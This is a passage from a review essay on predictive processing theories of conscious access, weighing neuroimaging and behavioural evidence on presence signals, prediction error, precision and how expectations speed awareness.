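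Thirty-six people categorised what appeared. They responded more slowly when the content violated the cue, and also when the presence or absence of a stimulus did (p = 0.004 for the second effect). Neither effect detectably depended on the other. Twenty-seven of them then saw similar trials in a scanner without reporting anything. Prediction errors about content affected activity patterns in early visual cortex, and prediction errors about presence affected the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes.

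The later journal article, *Distinguishing Neural Correlates of Prediction Errors on Perceptual Content and Detection* (Dijkstra, Warrington and colleagues, 2025), reports less clear-cut results. Activity patterns in the posterior sensory areas diverged only when the content was unexpected, but on those trials they also reflected errors about presence. The prefrontal cortex showed the reverse. Both regions therefore carry both kinds of error, but they differ in which kind mainly organises their responses.

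Participants made no reports, so the prefrontal result is unlikely to reflect the act of answering. But the experimenters changed what was on the screen and did not compare trials in which people saw and missed the same picture. The study gives good evidence that the brain processes whether something is there separately from what it is, but much weaker evidence that awareness depends on the brain's judgment that something is there.

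Barnett, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying content-invariant neural signatures of perceptual vividness*, looked at awareness more directly by reanalysing two experiments in which people rated how clearly they saw masked pictures. In one, 17 people saw a square or a diamond for 33 milliseconds and rated their view of it on a four-point scale from "no experience" to "clear experience", while magnetoencephalography (MEG) recorded the magnetic fields produced by their brain activity. The pattern of activity depended on the rating in much the same way for both shapes, and neighbouring ratings gave similar patterns. A model in which each shape had its own code for clarity did not fit the recordings at any time.

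The other experiment used fMRI with 29 people, who saw a rooster, a fish, a watering can or a football. A computer program that had learned to tell high from low visibility for the animals, using activity in visual, parietal and frontal areas, could also do so for the objects, and vice versa. Barnett and colleagues did not try to separate visibility from arousal or accuracy. Everyone also had to give a rating, so the shared signal might come from giving the rating.

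*Shared and Diverging Neural Dynamics Underlying False and Veridical Perception* adds that the signal tracks what people think they saw. Participants rated their confidence that a grating had appeared, including on trials with only noise. A confidence signal emerged 265 milliseconds after the stimulus, and a program trained on the noise trials could detect it on trials with a grating. The signal for a false percept thus resembles the signal for a real one, as one would expect if the brain infers that a stimulus is present.

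Imagery provides a similar but weaker result. *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* reports that, in the insula and two frontal regions, a program could use the neural code for the vividness of an imagined stimulus to predict the visibility of a real one, and vice versa. Its accuracy was only 52 to 53 percent, where guessing gives 50.

However, *Posterior but not frontal neural signatures of subjective visibility* found a difference between visible and invisible gratings at 130 to 170 milliseconds, over the back of the head but not the front. The researchers sensibly trained their program on a separate task without reports. But the program had learned to recognise where a grating was, so it would have missed any signal that was the same for every location. The result suggests that visibility affects the representation of contents early on, and leaves open whether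 a more general signal of presence follows.

### The beautiful loop

Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria (2025), in *A beautiful loop*, give the brain's model of itself a much larger role. They propose three conditions for consciousness. First, the brain must simulate a world, which determines what the organism can know or act upon. Second, inferences must compete to enter this world model, and only those that "coherently reduce long-term uncertainty" do so. Third, the brain must share the resulting beliefs recurrently throughout the system, so that the world model includes the knowledge that it exists. They call this last property epistemic depth and distinguish it from self-consciousness, because the model contains knowledge of itself as a whole and not only of a person.

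Formally, they add a hyper-model, a set of variables that represents and controls precision at every level of the hierarchy. Fleming's upper level condenses perception into a single judgement about whether something is there, whereas the hyper-model tracks how much weight the brain gives each of its sources and can change those weights together.

In the interview *Consciousness Catching Its Own Tail*, Laukkonen states the rule of entry differently. He says that the inferences with the highest confidence get in, provided that they fit the current model of reality. This is close to the best-guess view, but it isn't equivalent to the published rule, which is about reducing uncertainty. Suppose the listener's brain is 99 percent sure that the refrigerator is still humming. By the interview's rule, that inference should get in, because it has high confidence and fits everything else she believes.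 By the published rule, it should stay out, because confirming it would remove almost no uncertainty (0.06 in natural-log units, compared with 0.69 for a question with even odds).

The published rule therefore explains the hum better, but it has trouble with a familiar kitchen. The woman sitting there is also sure of the cups, yet she sees them. Laukkonen and colleagues could say that the cups belong to a model that keeps her uncertainty low over the long term, but so does the hum.

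### Reducing uncertainty and feeling it

The rule of entry is more compatible than it appears with Solms's theory, on which people are conscious of the uncertainty that their predictions leave. An inference can reduce uncertainty only where there is some. Friston co-authored both proposals, and both imply that people will not notice a perfectly predictable sound that has no bearing on anything, but may notice when it stops.

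Solms's view and the beautiful loop theory differ about which part of the episode reaches awareness. Suppose the silence in the kitchen makes the listener wonder whether the refrigerator has broken. On Solms's view, she is conscious because she has not settled the question, and the feeling should fade as she settles it. On the beautiful loop theory, an interpretation such as "the compressor has finished its cycle" enters awareness because it settles the question.

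A noise that nobody can identify is harder to explain with the loop. People can be vividly aware of an unexplained creak in the night, although no interpretation has won. Laukkonen and colleagues might answer that "something is moving downstairs" is itself an inference, and that an inference only has to reduce uncertainty in the long term. The thought increases uncertainty at first, but it may get the listener to go and look. This reading lets the theory accommodate worry, but it also makes it difficult to name an inference that couldn't eventually reduce uncertainty.

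An experiment could distinguish between the two theories by presenting ambiguous sounds that cause equally large errors at first, then resolving some of them with a later clue. Solms's theory predicts that the unresolved sounds should stay in awareness longer, while the published rule of the loop theory favours the sounds the clue explains.

### Testing the loop

Laukkonen says that the predictive hierarchy already has a lot of evidence and that competition between inferences is easy to test, but that the loop is harder. His evidence for the loop is that communication between brain regions breaks down when people lose consciousness, whether under anaesthetics such as propofol or during the brief cessations of consciousness that some meditators can bring on. These findings fit the theory, but they also fit any other theory that requires widespread communication, including the global workspace.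 They concern whether a person is conscious at all and don't show why one content becomes conscious and another does not. Whyte and colleagues point out that higher-order theories such as Fleming's have so far not addressed whether a person is conscious at all.

Sharing a belief is also different from knowing that one has it. Every office in a company could receive the same memo without anyone knowing that the others had it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains the theory as saying that recursive sharing makes the world model known as well as generated, and presumably the hyper-model supplies this knowledge. But the hyper-model represents precision, so the knowledge it supplies is about how much to trust each source. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) reports a stronger objection from Lerchner, that loops of this kind copy the structure of introspection without giving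 it any meaning of its own.

The inner screen model also ties awareness to interactions within the brain. Ramstead, Albarracin and colleagues (2023), in *The inner screen model of consciousness*, treat the brain as a set of nested parts, each of which gets information about the others only through the boundary between them. They propose that the boundaries involved in consciousness help to select actions, including mental actions such as attending. This resembles the criterion of Whyte's group, but applies to boundaries rather than beliefs. Fields, Albarracin and colleagues (2025), in *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?*, concede that it isn't clear what models of attentional control imply about the experience of controlling attention.

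### Noticing that one's mind has wandered

A reader can reach the end of a page and realise that she has been thinking about dinner. *Towards a computational phenomenology of mental action* (Sandved-Smith, Hesp and colleagues, 2021) models this realisation with three levels. The lowest represents what the agent perceives. The middle level represents whether its attention is focused or has wandered, which sets the precision of perception. The top level represents how aware the agent is of its own attention, which sets the precision of the evidence about whether that attention has wandered.

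This example, with invented numbers, illustrates what the top level contributes. Suppose the reader is initially 80 percent sure that she is concentrating. If she is monitoring herself well, a stray thought about dinner might have a probability of 0.9 if her mind has wandered and 0.1 if it hasn't. The thought raises her belief that her mind has wandered from 0.20 to 0.69, and she can choose to go back to the page. If she is monitoring herself poorly, the probabilities might be 0.55 and 0.45. The thought then raises her belief only to 0.23, and she goes on thinking about dinner.

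*Metacognitive Feelings* reports that the simulated agent goes through cycles of focus and wandering like those of people who meditate by concentrating on one thing. It is a proof of concept, and Sandved-Smith and colleagues leave fitting the model to data for later work. The cycles alone would not be strong evidence for a model of one's own attention, because the simulated network in *Modeling autonomous shifts between focus state and mind-wandering* switches between the two states without any belief about its attention. It follows a simple rule in which sensory input gains influence when the average error has been high and loses it when the error has been low. The network cannot notice that it has wandered, so people's reports of noticing would make a better test than the cycles.

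The reader's case also shows why noticing cannot be a general requirement for access. She could have planned the whole meal while her mind was wandering, and planning requires access to the thoughts involved. She did not have access to the fact that she was no longer reading. *Awareness of being*, which presents a more recent model of mind-wandering, suggests that attending to one's own mode of attention might help produce epistemic depth, but calls the connection speculative.

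### Whether the estimate comes before or after access

Most of the evidence for a presence signal would look the same if the signal were a consequence of access. Someone who already has access to a picture can judge that she saw something, and her brain must represent that judgement somehow. The best evidence would come from changing the upper level directly while leaving perception intact.

Even successfully disrupting the upper level might not show that access depends on it. The disruption might produce people like Block's imaginary patient, who has access to the X in his blind area without seeming to see it. That result would show that the upper level matters for the sense of having seen something, but not for access. The evidence that access depends on the upper level would be much stronger if people also lost the ability to bring up the X unprompted.

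People's estimates of their own reliability can also be poor. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, participants reported seeing a faint stimulus more often when they imagined it while trying to detect it. If they had known that their imagery was adding to the signal, they should have become more cautious, but their confidence also rose. The result is compatible with Fleming's model, which requires the brain to estimate whether a stimulus is present but doesn't require the estimate to be correct. It does suggest that the estimate depends on the strength of a signal but not much on its source.

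### Infants and other animals

A baby who watches a rattle and reaches for it seems to have at least some access to the rattle. Fleming thinks a brain may have to learn its upper level by first modelling particular contents and then abstracting the idea of presence from them, which could take a long time to develop. He also says this level may be rare among cognitive systems. If access requires it, young infants and many animals might have no access.

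He can avoid this by limiting the theory to reports, which babies don't make. The difficulty remains on the stronger reading he also considers, where awareness and reports about it share a mechanism. A baby might not need the upper level to reach for a rattle. "Nothing there" could be one more entry in her list of contents, alongside "rattle" and "face", and she could still choose which to reach for.

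The evidence on absence is mixed. Barnett and Fleming (2026), in *Distinct neural representations of perceptual and numerical absence in the human brain*, cite studies in which children master absence late. In their own experiment, adults took longer to report that a grating was absent than that it was present (0.32 seconds against 0.28), and MEG patterns differed between the two reports from 200 to 800 milliseconds after the stimulus. Activity that occurred only when people saw the grating would also produce this difference in patterns, so it does not show that absence has its own signal.

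Recordings from single neurons are more informative. Barnett and Fleming point to cells in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, and in a corresponding region in carrion crows, that fire before the animal reports that nothing appeared. An upper level that represents whether something is present may therefore not require language or a human cortex. However, the monkeys had learned to report absence for the experiment, and that training may have created the signal.

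## The view that these frameworks cannot say when access occurs

Karl Friston has co-written papers for all four camps in this dispute, linking awareness to the brain's best guess, to uncertainty that the brain has not resolved, to beliefs that can inform a choice, and to a world model that includes knowledge of itself. These proposals disagree about what people have access to, but they share the same mathematics. Rorot lists nine accounts of conscious experience that use it and finds two common ingredients, precision and complexity. But the brain also estimates precision and revises its beliefs during unconscious perception, so these ingredients cannot by themselves separate what a person notices from what she misses. Sceptics conclude that the mathematics does not specify when access occurs, and that any theory that does must rely on something else to do so.

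Some supporters share part of this worry, including Andy Clark, one of the best-known advocates of predictive processing. In *Predictive Processing and Consciousness*, Miller, Clark and Schlicht (2022) write that there is little agreement about where experience fits into the framework, and that early proposals were usually too general to make distinct predictions.

### A principle that applies to everything

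Hohwy himself makes the objection from generality in *Conscious self-evidencing*. An organism that keeps itself in existence also gathers evidence for its own model of itself and its surroundings, which he calls self-evidencing. If the free-energy principle is right, every self-organising system does this. Some of these systems are presumably not conscious, so self-evidencing cannot be sufficient for consciousness. The same reasoning applies within one person, since Whyte and colleagues accept that all behaviour, conscious or unconscious, serves to minimise free energy.

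A theorist could avoid the objection by holding that every self-organising system is conscious. Hohwy rejects this because nobody can get from the supposed consciousness of a simple organism to human consciousness without adding facts about how brains work, and the explanation would then rest on those facts. Even if the proposal were true, it would imply only that the woman at her desk was conscious all along, which nobody doubts. It would not explain access, such as why she missed the refrigerator's hum.

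A quantity that applies to everything can still mark a particular change if we can specify the value at which it happens. Everything has a temperature, for example, yet water at sea level boils at 100 °C. In *Predictive processing as a systematic basis for identifying the neural correlates*, Hohwy and Seth suggest that a content might enter the global workspace once the brain has reduced prediction error past some threshold. They leave open what sets the threshold, though they think it might vary with expected precision.

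Such a threshold would be hard to find. The refrigerator's hum and the familiar cups in the kitchen both cause little prediction error, yet the woman notices only the cups. As with Solms's theory, attention would have to explain the difference.

### Prediction without awareness

Predictive processing is a narrower claim about brains, so the objection from generality has less force against it. But brains also seem to make and correct predictions without the person being aware of it. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme has claimed that predictive coding is unconscious. Marvan and Havlík make the case in detail in *Is predictive processing a theory of perceptual consciousness?* and conclude that the framework describes at most the prerequisites of conscious perception. On their view, predictive mechanisms prepare a content and then pass it to other mechanisms that make it conscious.

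They say they are interested only in the step from unconscious to conscious perception, not in access in Block's sense. Their evidence still bears on access, because in almost every case they cite, researchers concluded that people were unaware of something when they failed to report or detect it.

Marvan and Havlík dispute the idea that a content becomes conscious when the brain updates its hypothesis about the world. In 2012 Hohwy wrote that if there is no prediction error to explain away, there is nothing to be aware of. Marvan and Havlík cite congenital amusia, a lifelong difficulty in perceiving music, as a counterexample. Some people with it cannot tell when a beat is irregular, yet their brains produce a normal mismatch negativity. In others, the brain responds to changes in pitch as small as an eighth of a tone. If the mismatch negativity is a sign of updating, the brain can update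 without the person noticing what has changed.

The study of irregular beats involved only two people, and the mismatch negativity might not reflect updating at all. But predictive theorists usually treat that response as evidence for their own account, so a defender of the updating idea would not want to rely on the second point. Friston and the dream researcher Allan Hobson have proposed that only updates at higher levels of the hierarchy are conscious. Marvan and Havlík answer that people are aware of colours and textures, which the visual system handles early, so "higher" would need a definition that nobody has given.

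Marvan and Havlík are less convincing when they argue that people can be conscious of something without any updating. One example is the Ames window, a flat trapezoid that looks like a rectangular window at an angle. It turns steadily in one direction, but viewers see it swing back and forth even when they know how it works. The brain's assumption that windows are rectangular never changes, so Marvan and Havlík infer that updating cannot be what makes viewers conscious of the window. But the viewer's estimate of where the window is pointing changes constantly. Similarly, in the example of locating a sound, the prior stayed at 0 while the estimate moved to 5, and the listener heard the sound at 5.

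The Kanizsa triangle has the same weakness as an example. Three black discs, each with a wedge missing, make viewers see a triangle whose edges are not on the page. Marvan and Havlík say no error signal could have produced the edges, because there is no input there. But the discs are input, and a triangle lying on top of them would explain the missing wedges. A familiar book lying still on a table is a better example. Eye movements may refresh the letters on its cover, but the viewer has no obvious need to keep updating its colour.

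Marvan and Havlík also object that a hypothesis can win without awareness, for which blindsight is the usual example. They cite an experiment by Petra Vetter and colleagues that tests prediction more directly. Two squares that flash alternately in different places usually look like one square jumping back and forth. Vetter's group flashed a target somewhere along the path, either in step with the apparent jump or out of step. People detected the target better when it was in step. At some of the faster flash rates, this was true even when they saw no motion. Their brains had apparently still predicted where a moving square would be.

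These cases show that predictive processing in general is not enough for access, but not that it is only a prerequisite. Access might consist in a particular kind of prediction, just as it might consist in a particular pattern of neural firing even though neurons also fire during unconscious perception. Marvan and Havlík can fairly reply that someone still has to specify which kind of prediction.

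Hohwy tried to say when access occurs in his 2013 book *The Predictive Mind*. He suggested that a content ignites the global workspace when the brain switches from revising its beliefs to acting on them. Marvan and Havlík object that people see distant aeroplanes and hear noises without acting on them. Whyte's group later proposed a criterion that avoids this objection, because it only requires a belief to be capable of guiding a choice. Another objection is harder to avoid. Hohwy uses action to explain why conscious perception is unified, but a belief full of contradictions could not guide an action. The belief would therefore have to be unified before it reached the workspace, so becoming conscious would not be what unified it.

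### Agreeing with everybody

Clark, Hohwy and Seth see it as a merit that predictive processing is compatible with most of the leading theories of consciousness. Schlicht and Dołęga (2021), in *You can't always get what you want*, see this as a weakness. The theories contradict one another. In global workspace theory, access requires a network that includes the frontal cortex, whereas Lamme's theory allows experience to arise from feedback within the visual areas at the back of the brain. Schlicht and Dołęga argue that predictive processing fits both because it makes no prediction that would rule out either.

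They illustrate the problem with an experiment on binocular rivalry by Stefan Frässle and colleagues. The eyes follow a moving image slowly and then flick back, so the researchers could tell from these reflexes which image a viewer was seeing without asking. When viewers did not have to report what they saw, most of the frontal activity disappeared. The lost activity may have reflected the work of reporting, or some frontal activity that matters for awareness may remain but be too weak to stand out. Redescribing the activity as predictions and errors does not help to decide between these explanations.

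This is a fair criticism of the framework, but specific models can do better. Weilnhammer's group proposed a specific role for the inferior frontal cortex in bistable perception, and tested it with magnetic pulses in an experiment that could have contradicted the proposal. But the result supported a particular model, and a predictive theorist could also have held that the frontal cortex has nothing to do with switching.

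### Room to fit the data

One basis for the objection from flexibility is that predictive processing includes models that disagree about what the connections between cortical areas carry. In the best-known version of predictive coding, descending predictions inhibit the neurons that signal error. But only about 10 to 20 percent of feedback connections end on inhibitory neurons, and most of the others excite the cells they reach. Michael Spratling's version fits this anatomy better. It divides the input by the prediction instead of subtracting one from the other, and it keeps error signals inside each area, so the ascending connections carry information about the most probable cause. An experimenter could therefore silence error signals between two areas only if the first version were correct.

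The philosopher Rosa Cao goes further, arguing that we could relabel the predictive account in traditional terms without changing what it implies about any data. Suppose a higher area expects a value of 3 and the input is 10. The lower area could send up either the error, 7, or the input, 10. A receiver that already has the expectation can work out either number from the other, so both messages have the same effect on it.

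That seems too strong. If neurons carry errors, they should fire less when the input matches the expectation, whereas neurons that carry the input should not. But Cao is right that the evidence often fits both labels, since neurons also fire less when they adapt to a constant stimulus. In a scanner study by Peter Kok and Floris de Lange, twenty people looked at a version of the Kanizsa triangle. Early visual cortex became more active where the illusory surface appeared and less active where the discs were. Even assuming a predictive account, the researchers could not tell whether the activity reflected a prediction, a violated prediction or both.

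Modellers have even more freedom when they simulate an experiment. Whyte and colleagues simulated the sleeping brain, which still responds to an odd tone within a short group but loses the late response to a break in the longer pattern. They took an existing two-level simulation and made the upper level's beliefs about how the pattern unfolds less precise, justifying the change by the low level of noradrenaline during sleep. The simulated late response almost vanished, and the early response remained.

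Whyte and colleagues accept that this does not explain why sleepers lose consciousness. The late response is also missing in rapid-eye-movement sleep, when people often have vivid dreams. To separate dreaming from dreamless sleep, they suggest a second change, to the precision of the link between the levels, which they connect with acetylcholine. Research on brain chemistry gives both changes some independent support. Still, using one change to explain the missing late response and another to explain the missing dreams comes close to adding a new adjustment for each fact.

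### A framework that is not a theory of consciousness

Hohwy and Seth accept much of this, since they count it as an advantage that predictive processing is not itself a theory of consciousness. They want to use it to make sense of findings that would otherwise be bare correlations. For example, researchers might find that a certain area is active whenever someone sees a striped patch. They could not work out from that correlation alone what to expect when she sees a face, or why that area should matter, but they might be able to with an account of what the area does for the rest of the brain.

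Such an account would also help separate an experience from its causes and effects in the brain. Suppose one brain state causes a second, which causes a third, and all three occur whenever a person sees a face. Only the second might belong to the experience. Two areas of visual cortex respond strongly to faces, and Hohwy and Seth suggest asking whether one sends prediction errors to the other. Researchers could then interfere with that signal and see whether the experience changed.

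Hohwy and Seth compare the framework to genetics. A correct account of how DNA sequences change would not by itself explain an animal's traits, because biologists also need to know how genes interact with cells, bodies and environments. Similarly, Hohwy and Seth look for the difference between conscious and unconscious creatures in the particular mechanisms by which each minimises free energy. One candidate is the ability to represent what would happen under different courses of action.

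The comparison is a good defence of the research programme, but it gives up the claim that the sceptics attack, because the particular mechanisms, rather than the framework, would then explain consciousness. Schlicht and Dołęga also doubt that the framework can guide research as promised. Researchers cannot interfere with error signals until they know which cells carry them, and the rival versions of predictive processing disagree about that. Much of the evidence about which brain area influences which comes from dynamic causal modelling, a statistical method that does not depend on predictive processing being true.

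Hohwy tries to identify the mechanisms by listing features of human experience and looking for kinds of self-evidencing that could explain each one. For example, some organisms can work out what they would come to believe if they took a certain action, and he thinks this helps explain why experience has a first-person perspective. He connects dreaming with a process that removes unneeded parts of the brain's model. He suggests that experience could keep flowing when nothing outside changes because the brain expects the world to change soon. He does not think any of this solves the hard problem of why physical processes come with experience at all.

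His proposal may help to distinguish people from viruses, but an account of access must distinguish between one person's perceptions. The woman at her desk can imagine the results of her actions, dream and expect change. She has these abilities both when she does not hear the refrigerator and when she notices that it has stopped. A list of what conscious creatures can do therefore does not show which of their perceptions they will be able to report.

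### A hard core and a protective belt

Whyte and colleagues do offer a criterion for individual contents, and they answer the charge of flexibility with an idea from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Lakatos held that a research programme has a hard core of basic claims, which need not be directly testable, and a protective belt of further assumptions, which yield predictions when combined with the core. When a prediction fails, scientists change the belt. The programme is progressive if the changes make it more precise or lead to new predictions. If they only explain away awkward results, it is degenerating, and scientists may eventually have to abandon it.

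The hard core here consists of the group's three commitments, including its criterion for access. The belt contains the structure of each model and the rules that connect the model with neurons and with people's reports. Whyte and colleagues acknowledge that the belt will provide the vast majority of the explanation. They also concede that modellers can almost always build many models that fit the same data, some of which may make contradictory predictions. They regard this as a strength because researchers can compare the models statistically.

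Whyte and colleagues give an example of how the protective belt might change. In the 2022 simulation of access without report, the observer chose among policies that depended on particular contents. Evidence from Dijkstra's group suggests that the brain may instead judge whether anything is present, regardless of what it is. If access turned out to depend on that judgement, they say, their 2022 model might not survive the challenge, but they could build another that included the judgement. By Lakatos's standard, the new model would be progress only if it predicted something further. Including the judgement would also leave little difference between their theory and Fleming's.

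Nearly all active inference models of attention assume that attending to something makes the signal from it more precise. Most of them would have to change if researchers found an effect of attention that could not be modelled in this way.

The theory can also be tested on how viewers trade reward against information. In the group's simulation of binocular rivalry, the viewer chooses which eye's image to attend to. While she attends to the face, her uncertainty about the house grows, until she can learn more by switching. If the signal from an attended image is right 70 percent of the time, its ambiguity is 0.61. If the experimenter dims the house so that its signal is right only 60 percent of the time, its ambiguity rises to 0.67, and the viewer should spend less time on it. A reward worth 0.06 on the same scale for seeing the house would cancel the difference. This gives the theory a way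 to explain how reward affects rivalry, which the best-guess account could not explain.

Whyte and colleagues say active inference would be in serious trouble if viewers did not make this trade-off. They admit that the test is difficult, because people differ in how fast they learn and how much they care about rewards, so the failure would have to show up across many experiments. Even a clear result would mainly concern how people direct their attention, since viewers could make the trade-off perfectly while the criterion for access was wrong. The group makes the same point about its other main prediction, that people become aware of a stimulus sooner when they are about to look at it. Experimenters are now testing that prediction.

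Whyte and colleagues think the theory is more likely to fail in less dramatic ways. Its models might fit individual experiments but not generalise, or models of different conscious phenomena might share no consistent features. The most important possible failure for access is that models of conscious and unconscious perception might turn out to look the same. At present they differ in how decisive the upper-level belief becomes, and the modellers took their standard for decisiveness from reports.

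### Where the criteria come from

The rival accounts depend on the framework to different degrees.

| Account | What the framework supplies | What marks access | Main source of that mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | Hypotheses and their probabilities | Having the highest posterior | The framework itself |
| Solms | Errors and their precision | Bearing on a choice between needs that reflexes cannot settle | Research on emotion and the brainstem |
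| Whyte and colleagues | Beliefs, policies and expected free energy | Being able to inform a choice between distinct options | Models of tasks that mostly require reports |
| Fleming | A hierarchy of inferences | A judgement that something is present | Higher-order theories of consciousness |
| Dołęga and Dewhurst | Competition between hypotheses | Wide influence on memory, speech and action | Dennett's multiple drafts model |

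The best-guess view takes its criterion most directly from the framework, and unconscious perception is a bigger problem for it than for any of the others. This is probably because brains minimise error whether or not the person notices, so a criterion based only on error and probability tends to count unconscious states as conscious. The other accounts exclude those states by adding a condition, and in each case that condition provides most of the explanation of access.

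The framework did help Whyte and Smith's simulation explain when the late brain wave appears. A theory that mentioned only wide availability would not have explained this timing. But the rule for when the observer could report the square came from outside the framework.

Supporters could make a stronger case by measuring prediction error or precision before a person reports anything and using the measurement to forecast what she will notice. The forecast would have to succeed where a theory that does not invoke predictive processing was wrong or made no forecast. Sceptics could then no longer attribute the explanation entirely to the added assumptions.

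## Do expected or surprising things reach awareness first?

Even if access tracks prediction error, researchers have to decide which error to measure before they can use it to predict what someone will notice. The error changes when the brain revises its estimate, and weighting errors by precision can reverse which of two is larger.

In the example of locating a sound, the prior guess is again 0, with precision 1, and the observation from the ear is again 10. Only the clarity of the sound varies, which gives the observation a precision of 0.25, 1 or 4.

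| | Faint sound (precision 0.25) | Medium sound (precision 1) | Clear sound (precision 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error before updating | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Estimate after updating | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Residual error | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Residual error × precision | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Remaining variance | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Size of the revision | 2.0 | 12.6 | 32.4 |

The bottom row measures the revision by its complexity, as in the table for Fleming's model.

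A faint sound leaves more residual error and uncertainty than a clear one but is harder to notice, so access can't simply go to whatever leaves the most of either. Solms holds that people feel the residual error and the uncertainty that goes with it, so his account needs the error to be weighted by precision. Precision-weighted error is largest for the clear sound, but so are the size of the belief revision and the precision of the final belief. Varying the strength of a signal therefore cannot show which of the three determines access.

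Varying what the listener expects can separate these accounts. Suppose she expects the medium sound at 8 instead of 0, so that her estimate settles at 9. The weighted residual error is then 1 instead of 5, and the revision is 0.6 instead of 12.6. If access depended on either quantity, she should notice unexpected sounds more readily. The remaining variance is 0.5 in both cases, so precision alone predicts no difference. The best-guess view predicts that expected things reach awareness first, because a hypothesis with a high prior needs less evidence to become the best guess.

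### Waiting for a face or a house

Pinto, van Gaal and colleagues (2015) tested these competing predictions in *Expectations accelerate entry of visual stimuli into awareness*, using flash suppression. They showed one eye flickering coloured patterns that faded over 6.5 seconds, and the other eye a photograph of a face or a house that started out invisible and grew stronger over the same period. Participants pressed a key as soon as they saw any picture.

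Before each trial, participants read the word "face", "house" or "neutral". After "face", a face appeared 74 percent of the time, a house 10 percent and no picture 16 percent. After "house", the percentages for faces and houses were swapped. After "neutral", faces and houses each appeared 42 percent of the time.

We can use these percentages to estimate roughly what the best-guess view implies. Suppose that a face becomes visible when its posterior probability reaches 0.95, and that the evidence favours a face equally over a house and over no picture. The evidence then has to favour a face by about 7 to 1 after the word "face", 26 to 1 after "neutral" and 171 to 1 after "house". Since the evidence grows as the picture strengthens, the expected face should become visible first.

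In Fleming's model, awareness depends on judging that something is present. The chance that some picture would appear was 84 percent after every cue, but the model still gives expected pictures an advantage because it adds up the support for each possible picture, weighted by how likely that picture was. With evidence of 10 to 1 for the picture shown, the probability that something is there is 0.98 for an expected picture, 0.97 after a neutral cue and 0.92 for an unexpected one. The model therefore predicts the same order.

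People responded sooner to expected pictures. The table gives the difference between expected and unexpected trials, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people. These values were calculated from the published *t* statistics.

| Experiment | People analysed | Cue and task | Advantage for expected pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | Predictive word; press for any picture | 0.42 |
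| 2 | 32 | Predictive word; separate faces and houses from other pictures | 0.61 |
| 3a | 38 | Predictive word; press for any picture | 0.76 |
| 3b | 35 | Predictive symbol, such as a square for a face | 0.49 |
| 3c | 45 | Word that predicted nothing | Not significant |
| 4, with suppression | 38 | Predictive word; press for any picture | 0.43 |
| 4, without suppression | 38 | Predictive word; press for any picture | 0.09 |

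These effects are moderate and recur across five tests. But the first two experiments were not independent, because nearly everyone in the second had already taken part in the first.

The third experiment tested why a cue helps. A word like "face" might speed things up because people associate it with faces. Symbols have no such associations, but they still helped. Words that predicted nothing helped in the first 30 trials but not over the whole session. Pinto and colleagues suggest that people quickly unlearned an association that was no use to them. *Unpredictive linguistic verbal cues accelerate congruent visual targets into awareness*, a later experiment with the same technique, found that such words did help. The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because a lifetime of hearing "face" around faces also creates a prior expectation, and a predictive theorist could expect that to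 take some trials to wear off.

### Seeing sooner, or saying so sooner

A key press shows when someone is willing to report a picture, which may not be when she first sees it. Suppose she has just read the word "face" when a curved, skin-coloured patch becomes visible through the flicker. She might press the key at once. If the word had been "house", she might have waited to see more, even though her experience could be identical in both cases.

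Researchers separate these possibilities by comparing correct detections with false ones. Suppose a person detects 60 percent of faint faces and reports a face on 10 percent of trials without one. A cue then raises her detections to 75 percent. If her false reports rise to about 19 percent, she has only lowered her standard for reporting a face. If they stay at 10 percent, she has become better at telling a face from no face, which researchers call an increase in sensitivity.

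Pinto and colleagues had participants press the same key for faces and houses, so the cue could not prepare the right finger. On blank trials in the first experiment, which had no picture, participants pressed the key by mistake 3.8 percent of the time after a predictive cue and 2.9 percent after a neutral one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Without the flickering patterns, expected pictures had no reliable advantage over unexpected ones, which suggests that the cue did not merely speed up responses. But people may already respond to a plainly visible picture as fast as they can, in which case a cue could not help. And blank trials contain no curved patch that might tempt someone to press early, so we can infer little from the low rate of false alarms about how much of a face participants needed to see. Pinto and colleagues concede that subtle biases could have contributed.

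In an experiment published in 2011 by Lucia Melloni, Caspar Schwiedrzik and colleagues, sixteen people looked at letters, numbers and symbols hidden among random dots and rated how clearly they saw each one (reprinted in Schwiedrzik, *The Role of Previous Experience in Conscious Perception*, 2011). In a run of eleven trials, the same character became clearer step by step until the sixth trial and then fainter again. People reported seeing it 42 percent of the time as it became clearer, and 59 percent of the time as it became fainter, when they knew what to look for. This knowledge helped as much as making the character 1.2 steps clearer, out of six steps.

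Nine of the participants repeated the task with a different character on every trial. The advantage when characters were becoming fainter shrank, from 59 percent seen to 52. The researchers then tested whether people had just become more willing to say "seen". They gave ten new people runs that only became fainter and sometimes included an unexpected character. If people had only become more willing to say "seen", they should have rated the unexpected characters generously too, but they rated them about as low as characters in random order.

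That rules out a general readiness to say "seen", but not a readiness specific to the expected character. Someone waiting for an R might accept a few dots in the right places as an R while staying strict about a 7. But expectation made no difference at the faintest level, where the character was practically indistinguishable from noise, so people apparently needed some real evidence before they accepted the expected character. It is hard to calculate sensitivity from the ratings, though, because they had no right or wrong answers.

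*Content-specific expectations enhance stimulus detectability by increasing perceptual sensitivity* (Stein and Peelen, 2015) concludes that expectations make people better at detecting a stimulus, which the other two experiments could not quite establish. Plain striped patches also become easier to detect when people know the tilt in advance, so the benefit does not depend on familiar objects. Esther De Loof and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2016. When people had to pick out individual items, predictive information sped up awareness by changing where they set their threshold, not by making processing more efficient.

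The tasks were different, so both could be right. But even a gain in sensitivity doesn't establish that experience changed. A birdwatcher looking for a kingfisher can ignore anything moving that isn't blue. She will make fewer mistakes, but this may be because she uses what she sees better, even though the river looks the same to her as before.

Forced choices partly solve this problem. Jimenez and colleagues describe a design in which two displays appear one after the other. Both contain a stimulus, but only one contains the feature that matters. An expectation experiment could hide a face in one display and a scrambled face in the other, then ask the participant which had the face. Lowering her standard for reporting a face would not help her, because she has to choose one of the displays. But a correct choice would not show that she saw the face, since blindsight patients also choose correctly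 between things they say they cannot see.

### Failing to see what one did not expect

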